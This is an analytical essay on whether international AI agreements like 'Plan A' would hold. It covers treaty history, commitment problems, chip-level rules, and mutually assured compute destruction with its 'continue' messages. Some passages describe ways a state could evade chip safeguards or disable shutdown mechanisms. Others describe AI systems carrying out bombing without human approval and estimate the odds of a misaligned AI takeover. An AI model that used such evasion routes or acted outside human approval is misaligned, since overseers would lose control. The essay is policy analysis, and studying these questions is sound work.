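Extra warships probably became more valuable to Japan as war approached, and to that extent the case fits the argument. But their growing value led Japan to withdraw openly, and navies had already been building cruisers over the treaty weight limit in the calmer 1920s. Japan's ambitions in Asia explain the collapse of the naval treaties better than any opportunity to cheat.

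### An international atomic monopoly

The closest historical parallel to a negotiated AI monopoly is a 1946 plan for atomic energy that never came into force. A board chaired by David Lilienthal, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, drew it up that March for a committee led by the American diplomat Dean Acheson. Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. National governments could still have run small research reactors and used radioactive isotopes in medicine.

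The Acheson–Lilienthal report rejected a simpler system, in which states would own plants that could make material for bombs and inspectors would watch them. The same plants could also make fuel for power stations, so inspectors would have had to judge the owners' intentions. If only the proposed international Authority could run these plants, any plant run by a state would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

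The board also considered what would happen if a state seized the Authority's plants on its territory. It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among the nations. If five powers each hosted two equal plants, a power that seized its two would face rivals with eight, and they would know at once that the agreement was over. Surprise might give it a short head start, but not a lasting lead. Some proposals for placing AI data centres in several countries use the same reasoning. Dispersal would not have protected against hidden plants, so the board relied on the Authority's control of uranium to guard against those.

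Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, toughened it by insisting on swift punishment for violators that no state could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

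Each side's proposal would have left the other vulnerable for a time. Baruch's terms required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and open its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A simpler obstacle was that Stalin probably had no intention of giving up the crash programme he had ordered in August 1945.

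Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) takes the more optimistic view that the Baruch Plan was not hopelessly far from working and that the world was closer to a cold war then than it is now. The second claim may be fair, but Stalin's bomb programme makes the first hard to accept. The episode shows how difficult it is to set up a monopoly on a weapon that one state already has and another badly wants, but it cannot show whether members of the Authority would have cheated, because no state joined.

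### When power is about to shift

James Fearon gave a general explanation for this kind of failure in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one state expects to become much stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later. Its rival may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that several apparently different causes of war have this structure, and that bargains fail when the shift in power is large and fast.

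A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two states share an income of 100 a year. A war would destroy 10 a year for ever and give the winner the remaining 90. One state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 72 a year to it. Next year its chance will fall permanently to 40 per cent. Its rival could then expect 54 a year from fighting and would never accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 46. Even if the rival gave up the whole 100 this year, the declining state would average only about 49 a year at a discount factor of 0.95, so it does better to fight now.

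If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 70 per cent, the rival could expect just 27 from a later war, and a bargain could give the declining state more than 72. The cutoff for such a bargain is about 67 per cent. A larger drop spread over several years might also allow a bargain, because the declining state could collect concessions along the way, but a fast takeoff would rule this out.

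In an AI agreement, the shift in power might come from a covert project, but it might equally come from legal research or limits that are about to expire. A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to leave or attack even if nobody has cheated. Fearon and Powell's theory therefore supports the claim that decisive capability makes agreements unstable, but it predicts open breakdown as readily as secret defection. Japan's withdrawal in 1934 and the American withdrawal in 2018 both fit the theory to some extent, since each state expected the agreement to leave it worse off later. Domestic politics also influenced both decisions, and nobody can say how much of either one the theory explains.

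In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman raises a similar objection to Plan A. The plan would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive to China and hard for the United States to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Friedman argues that monitoring can reveal whether a state has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rules as relative power changes.

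*Freeing Thucydides*, a LessWrong post that Bayesian Investor quotes, suggests that powerful AI systems could enforce promises that a rising state cannot otherwise make believable. Bayesian Investor expects this ability to be weak at the start, when Plan A needs it most, and to grow later. States would also have to trust the enforcing systems, and how to establish that trust is a large part of what an AI agreement is supposed to give researchers time to work out.

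### Inspections that reveal too much

Better inspections make secret cheating easier to catch, but they can also endanger the state that admits the inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. As Lamberth and Scharre quote them, a state has to be transparent enough to reassure its rival, but transparency may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection is strong enough to catch cheating and limited enough to be safe.

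Suppose that inspectors have to visit at least 30 of a state's 100 sensitive sites to deter cheating, and that a rival who learned about more than 50 could plan a successful surprise attack. Visiting 30 to 50 sites would deter cheating without making such an attack possible. If the gains from cheating grew until deterrence required at least 60 visits, no safe level of inspection would remain. An agreement could fail in this second way as decisive capability approaches, because members would need to see more of one another's AI work just as that work became more worth stealing or sabotaging.

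Coe and Vaynman test their theory on the interwar arms race, the Cold War and Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had good reason to fear inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The nuclear test ban negotiations are another example. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the two sides differed over the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, would allow three. That summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and banned all others, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

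Satellites later made more ambitious treaties possible, because each superpower could count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre note that the 1972 treaties on missiles and missile defences relied on each side's own intelligence. Counting silos also did little to help an attacker, since missile submarines at sea could still retaliate. Counting chips would be the nearest equivalent in an AI agreement.

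Commercial secrets can also cause this problem. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of verifying their own draft agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* predicts that states will accept more transparency if they see greater risks from AI, so fear of catastrophe might keep a safe level of inspection available for longer. In the 1946 negotiations, however, the horror of Hiroshima did not persuade Stalin to let inspectors in.

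### How long Plan A might last

Several major arms treaties have ended for reasons other than secret violations. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as the main obstacles to extending it. Astral Codex Ten treats New START and the Iran deal as precedents for Plan A, and concludes that the plan's members should try to get what they need from it within a decade or two.

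The AI Futures Project, which published the plan, is not confident that the deal would last even that long. Friedman reports that its analysis gives a roughly 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The figure probably comes from *Deal Decline*, a supplement to the plan. Friedman does not explain the method or say how much of the risk comes from cheating and how much from politics.

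If the risk were the same every year, 48 per cent over ten years would mean about 6.3 per cent a year, or 51 per cent over the 11 years from 2029 to 2040. A constant rate is only the simplest assumption. The risk should rise as AI approaches decisive capability if the main danger is the temptation to cheat. If the main danger is political, the risk should instead follow elections, wars and changes of leader, as it did for most of the treaties above.

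A failed deal would not necessarily end in disaster. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the plan, estimates a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt Plan A, which leaves a 28 per cent chance of a takeover. If this estimate and the 48 per cent chance of the deal failing in its first ten years describe the same attempts, at least 20 of those 48 percentage points would be failures without an AI takeover, even if every takeover followed such a failure. A damaged agreement might still slow a race, or its members might repair it.

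## Safeguards that lower the payoff from breakout

A state that is thinking of breaking an agreement compares its expected payoff, V(1 − p)w, with what it gets by staying in. So far staying in has been worth 1. If it is worth C instead, the agreement is stable when

V(1 − p)w < C.

A safeguard can lower the defector's chance of winning (w), make winning less valuable (V), or make the agreement worth more (C). With C = 1, V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as w is no higher than 0.74. Cutting V to 1.3 raises that limit to 0.85, and increasing C to 1.2 instead raises it to 0.89.

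### Inspections or rules built into chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using chips with a built-in security processor. Under a *verification-only* agreement, the chips can prove what they have computed but will run anything. Under a *ruleset* agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as a very large training run for a model that has not passed safety checks. New rules take effect only if all the major powers, or a large majority of members, have signed them.

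Built-in rules seem to offer stronger protection than verification alone, unless one state secretly finds a way around them. A government cannot simply turn them off, and manufacturing ordinary chips would give the others time to react. But if one state secretly evaded the rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted, and where every power has to sign a change, the cheat could refuse. Under a verification-only agreement, the victim could use its own data centres for forbidden work as soon as it learned of the violation.

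In the earlier detection example, a cheat that was discovered still won half the time. If its rivals' chips stayed locked and a discovered cheat won 80 per cent of the time, w could never fall below 0.8. This is above the limit of 0.74, so even very good detection would not deter cheating. A failed search for a loophole also does the searcher little harm if nobody notices it. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-only agreements are probably more stable, if verification is enough to deal with the dangers.

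Aarne and Petrie make an exception for violations that would be decisive almost at once. If a few hours of forbidden work could give a state a decisive advantage, other states' freedom to respond would not protect them, and only chips that blocked the work would help. In April 2025 they did not find this plausible. But Davidson estimates that an intelligence explosion in 2040, after a long build-up of compute, could take just 14 hours, so the exception might eventually become the normal case.

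Verification is fairly cheap. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Rules built into chips would probably cost more. Rival blocs that distrust each other might each have to supply a security processor for every chip, which in Aarne and Petrie's example raises the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent. The rules would also have to detect dangerous work from technical data alone, which may not be fully possible.

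Either system fails if a state tampers with the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one in a thousand finished devices, chosen at random, to check for tampering. These checks would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 altered chips. But a thief might need only one altered chip to steal a powerful model, and the checks would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. They therefore protect much better against a large secret cluster than against the theft of a model that such a cluster could use as a starting point.

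### How compute destruction would work

Plan A uses a much harsher safeguard, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). As Davidson describes it in the Forethought essay, the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. China builds in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the United States. If either side catches the other breaking the deal, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

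*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains the choice of sites. The United States could not defend data centres in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck them before leaving so that China could not use them. If the sites were further away, the two countries might fight over them, the owner might manage to keep them, or neither side might bother to destroy them. Each country also keeps some compute in "cold storage", in roughly the pre-deal proportions, to fall back on if the deal fails.

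MACD would lower w by stopping cheats who would otherwise win even after being caught. The table gives the longest average time to discovery that would keep the agreement stable with V = 1.5 and p = 0.1, assuming that destruction always works and that a cheat caught too late wins.

| Length of breakout | No destruction: a discovered cheat wins half the time | Immediate destruction | Destruction after two days |
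|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 months | 40 months | 40 months |
| 15 days | 20 days | 50 days | 43 days |
| 14 hours | 19 hours | 47 hours | Always too late |

Perfect destruction would let inspectors take about two and a half times as long, which is a large improvement, but it does nothing about a project that nobody finds. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a 20 per cent risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the members to act, and a 50 per cent risk that the deal breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. MACD mainly addresses the risk of breakdown or weakening.

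### Detecting and destroying in time

Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation fast enough. Even if they caught an intelligence explosion halfway through, the defector could copy its model weights and new algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres, then start the race to rebuild with a large lead. To protect the monitoring, he proposes that AIs everywhere refuse to look for weaknesses in it, though people trying to improve it would need some of the same help.

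The defector could also prepare for the attack by disrupting its rival's forces, flying in troops to defend the data centres and secretly disabling the shutdown mechanism in the chips. Davidson suggests keeping each country's military well away from its own data centres. The "continue" messages have an advantage over bombs here, because a government only has to stop sending them. If the chips needed a new message every day, they would run for at most a day after the messages stopped. A shorter interval would protect better against cheating, but a technical fault could then shut down an honest member's economy.

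More members make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also cheat together.

Friedman complains that Plan A treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations and not as sovereign states. Both would have to accept foreign data centres that a neighbouring great power might one day bomb, and either could demand a lot in return or change its mind.

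### Choosing to destroy

Davidson worries most that a government would decide not to carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects its rival to strike back. Under MACD, the same expectation discourages a country from punishing a cheater. If the United States cheats and China destroys its data centres, the United States can destroy China's in return, so China has a reason not to strike.

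Destruction could also damage China's position in the race that followed. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute and China has 20 per cent. The United States has 80 per cent of the compute in cold storage and China has 8 per cent. If, very roughly, each country's chance of beating the other equals its share of their combined compute, China would have a 36 per cent chance if it raced at once, but only 9 per cent if both sides first lost their newer data centres and had to race with the compute in cold storage. Even if the later race were perfectly safe, China would choose destruction only if it thought an immediate race had more than a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe.

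The United States' chance, by contrast, would rise from 64 to 91 per cent, so its threat to destroy Chinese data centres would be much easier to believe. MACD might therefore deter China better than it would deter the United States. This calculation leaves out the defector's head start, which would matter most in an immediate race, and the possibility that destruction would lead both sides to return to negotiations. Either could make destruction more attractive to China.

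The economic cost would be enormous for both sides. Because robots could quickly rebuild what was lost, Plan A keeps chip factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. Davidson says these factories and robots would by then make up most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and companies would fight much harder against losing everything.

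*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is more optimistic. It argues that if each side can reliably wreck its own sites, neither can gain by seizing or defending them, and both end up roughly where they began. This gives good reason to think a breakdown need not lead to war, but less reason to think governments would accept the economic loss. Kokotajlo has conceded that they might not.

### No missile on the radar

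In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that a dangerous AI project would give no signal as clear as a missile launch. Radar stations can detect missiles, and each nuclear power knows the other has such stations. Nuclear deterrence would work much worse if governments had to rely on a panel of quarrelling experts to decide whether missiles were in the air.

If the signal were ambiguous, governments would also worry that somebody might use MACD for another purpose. A country that depended less on AI chips could wreck both sides' data centres to gain an economic advantage. An unstable leader could do it for no good reason. Each government would be giving its greatest rival a definite way to cripple its economy in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger from AI.

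Plan A also has few rules for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a joint ban. 1a3orn points out that agreements normally exist to replace such confrontations with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do.

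One of the scenario's authors replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that even without one, research transparency and MACD would improve on the present. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that he imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, as Allied staffs were in the Second World War, rather than two governments that sign a treaty and go home.

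Constant contact could prevent many misunderstandings, but it would not make the evidence of cheating clearer. A smaller first response might help more. Since licences can apply to individual chips, a government could suspend one suspicious data centre while inspectors examined it, and reserve the threat to destroy everything for a case both publics could understand. The two governments would still need to agree beforehand on what justified a suspension and how long it could last.

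### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also threaten one another's AI projects without signing an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*, the three expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, such as cyberattacks, tampering by insiders and strikes on data centres or their power supplies.

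*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the deterrence argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, it would therefore sabotage the American project, and the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are true would be about 50 per cent.

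If the threat of attack worked, it could produce something close to an agreement. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues that if no country could build superintelligence alone without being attacked, AI would have to develop on terms that the powers accepted at least tacitly. It would advance more slowly, and no single country or company could dominate. A country would then get much of what it wants from a negotiated monopoly without having to agree to give up its lead.

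Under MACD, inspectors help the attacker find violations, and the data centres stand where it can easily destroy them. A saboteur, by contrast, has to rely on spies, who may misread a rival's progress, and might have to strike a nuclear power's own territory. It also has to keep its methods secret, which makes it harder to convince the rival that they would work. But sabotage can be used against a country that never joined the agreement, and it doesn't require building an economy in a foreign desert. It could also serve as a backup if a treaty failed.

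### Making victory less valuable

Some safeguards would reduce V, the defector's gain from winning, without changing its chance of winning. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Fearon expects nuclear powers to stay vulnerable to one another even after AGI. If they do, V is already lower than a government hoping for total dominance might think.

States could try to preserve that vulnerability. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*, a country promises that its AI will not threaten other states' security, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The country could keep most of the other benefits of its lead. Members could ban foreseeable threats such as highly advanced missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted during the Cold War. To verify that nobody was working on an unforeseen threat, inspectors would have to watch a country's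 entire research system.

A *balance-of-power guarantee* goes further and prevents any country from getting too far ahead. Members might limit one another's compute, share their best models or give each bloc a veto over major training runs. The leader would have to give up much of its advantage, so it would prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee. Laggards have good reason to refuse that offer, because they might be too weak to object by the time somebody invented a new way to defeat nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie therefore think laggards may demand a balance of power while they still have military and economic leverage.

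Members could also agree that the winner must share the gains. In the following extension of Aarne and Petrie's model, the winner has to give part of V to the loser if there is no catastrophe, with V = 1.5 and p = 0.1.

| Share the winner gives up | What the winner keeps | What the loser gets | Highest w the agreement can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
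| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | No limit |

Sharing also makes suspicion less dangerous. Without sharing, at w = 0.70, a state does better to cheat once it puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 17 per cent. If the winner has to give up 0.2, that threshold rises to 39 per cent.

A dominant state would be hard to hold to its word, but members could build some protections in advance. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing shared models on other states' secure chips in a way that the original developer cannot reverse. Forethought wants the rules for its joint project's AI to prevent loyalty to any single country or person. But a state running a covert project could leave out these protections, so they would do more to restrain a country that won openly with a shared system than one that won in secret. A rival's surviving nuclear weapons would restrain either country.

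### Making the agreement worth more

Plan A promises its members large benefits. In Astral Codex Ten's description of the scenario, each American starts to receive a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033, rising to $1.6 million by 2035 in deflation-adjusted dollars. Other countries that follow the rules get data centres, access to the best AI and a share of future wealth. In the earlier detection illustration, raising C from 1 to 1.2 would cut the period when cheating is worthwhile from the last 7.3 months of work to the last 2.5.

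Growth alone might not have this effect, because the winner of a race would take over a richer world. If V rose as fast as C, the temptation would stay the same. Shared wealth helps if governments care less about each additional gain as they get richer, but it does little if they mainly want to be ahead of everyone else.

The benefits also have to depend on good behaviour. Forethought's project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Even non-members could qualify if they did not train forbidden models or attack members. They could buy access to the project's AI, trade in products made with it, and get a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all of this. That might deter a small country with little hope of winning a race, but a great power close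 to decisive capability could expect to replace whatever it lost.

Concessions to the leader are harder to get right, because they can make the leader more likely to sign but the laggard more likely to cheat. If the laggard gives up some of its benefits, C might rise to 1.1 for the leader and fall to 0.9 for the laggard. With V at 1.5 and p at 0.1, the leader would then keep the agreement up to a w of 0.81, but the laggard only up to 0.67. Extra benefits from joint projects would avoid this problem, but someone would have to fund them.

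Salib (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat makes staying out worse without making membership better. It might persuade China to join, but a government that signed only under pressure would have less reason to stay once the pressure eased.

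Plan A does the opposite and lets China catch up. Davidson considers this the plan's other serious weakness in the essay on dry tinder. If the deal failed and nobody carried out MACD, China would have nearly as much compute as the United States, full knowledge of the best algorithms and a stronger industrial base. He still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance, but he would prefer a version that better preserves the current balance of power.

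Setting the ceiling further below decisive capability would lengthen a breakout but make permitted AI less useful. If a lower ceiling cut C from 1 to 0.9, the danger period in the detection illustration would grow from 7.3 months to 11, so the lower ceiling would have to add at least 3.7 months to a breakout to be worthwhile. That seems achievable if the forbidden AI can do its own research and the permitted AI cannot. Kokotajlo expects that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change the world as much as the internet over 20 years, so members could still have much to lose under a low ceiling.

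Plan A sets a much higher ceiling on AI capability, at the level of top human experts. Scott Alexander argues that people could keep such systems under control in secure data centres. But the same systems could do AI research for a defector, which makes a ceiling at this level one of the more tempting to break.

### If the host takes over

A different kind of breakout could happen in Forethought's joint project, where the country that hosts the best AI could seize it. Ownership and voting rules offer only limited protection. Although the United States would hold a majority of the votes, it could not change the AI's basic rules or release its weights unless at least five of the other eight founders agreed.

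The United States could, however, block any major decision by itself, because major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty counts enforcement as a major decision, so unless a separate rule stopped an accused member from voting, the United States could veto action against its own takeover. The voting rules would therefore restrain an American government only if it wanted to keep the project legitimate.

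For that case, Forethought relies on its kill switches and on splitting the encrypted weights among the founders. The host's best chance of getting the weights might be while the model is running, since the computer needs them in usable form then. The host could also try to disable the kill switches first.

Siting half the compute outside the United States would limit the damage if those safeguards failed. If the United States seized everything on its own territory, the other founders would still have half of the project's compute, though the United States could add chips from its own companies. The 1946 atomic plan was safer in this respect, because a country that seized the plants on its territory would have had only a fifth of the total. Forethought's proposal keeps half the compute in the United States partly to get American agreement and partly because electricity is cheaper there.

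The other founders would have one more source of leverage, because four of them supply essential parts of the chip industry and could cut off a host that took over the project. Losing those supplies could hurt the host badly in a race lasting years, but the chips it already had would matter far more in one lasting weeks.

If each of the nine founding governments had a kill switch, any of them could stop the project by mistake or threaten to stop it to extract concessions. Hackers would also have nine governments to target. Requiring several governments to act together would reduce these risks, but would give a host more time to complete its takeover.

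### Safeguards in a fast takeoff

A safeguard that works over a year may be useless over two weeks. The table applies Davidson's estimates for a breakout in 2033 and 2040.

| Safeguard | Breakout in two weeks | Breakout in 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Verification followed by a political decision | Could work if governments decide within days | Almost certainly too slow |
| Rules built into chips | Work until somebody gets around them | Work until somebody gets around them |
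| Withholding "continue" messages | Could work with daily messages | Needs automatic detection and very frequent messages |
| Bombing or sabotage | Needs forces or agents already in place | Needs an almost automatic response |
| Split weights | Protect a joint model unless the host extracts it | The same, with less time to correct a failure |
| Guarantees and shared benefits | Do not depend on reaction time | Do not depend on reaction time |

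The last row is less reassuring if a breakout is so fast that w is close to 1, because guarantees and benefits then have to outweigh almost certain victory. With p at 0.1, either C would have to exceed 1.35 or V would have to fall below about 1.11. Keeping compute scarce, as Davidson prefers, would partly avoid this problem by slowing the breakout.

Davidson also suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb the data centres of any country that breaks the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would make the response faster and the threat much more credible, but it would also make false alarms disastrous. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day would have about a one-in-three chance of destroying the data centres by mistake over 11 years.

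Governments would also have to trust the AI that carried out automatic enforcement. In Astral Codex Ten's account, Plan A puts aligned AIs in charge of nuclear weapons only around 2040, once researchers are very certain they have solved alignment. By Davidson's estimates, a breakout would take only two weeks in 2033, so governments might want automatic enforcement years before they had an AI they could trust with it.
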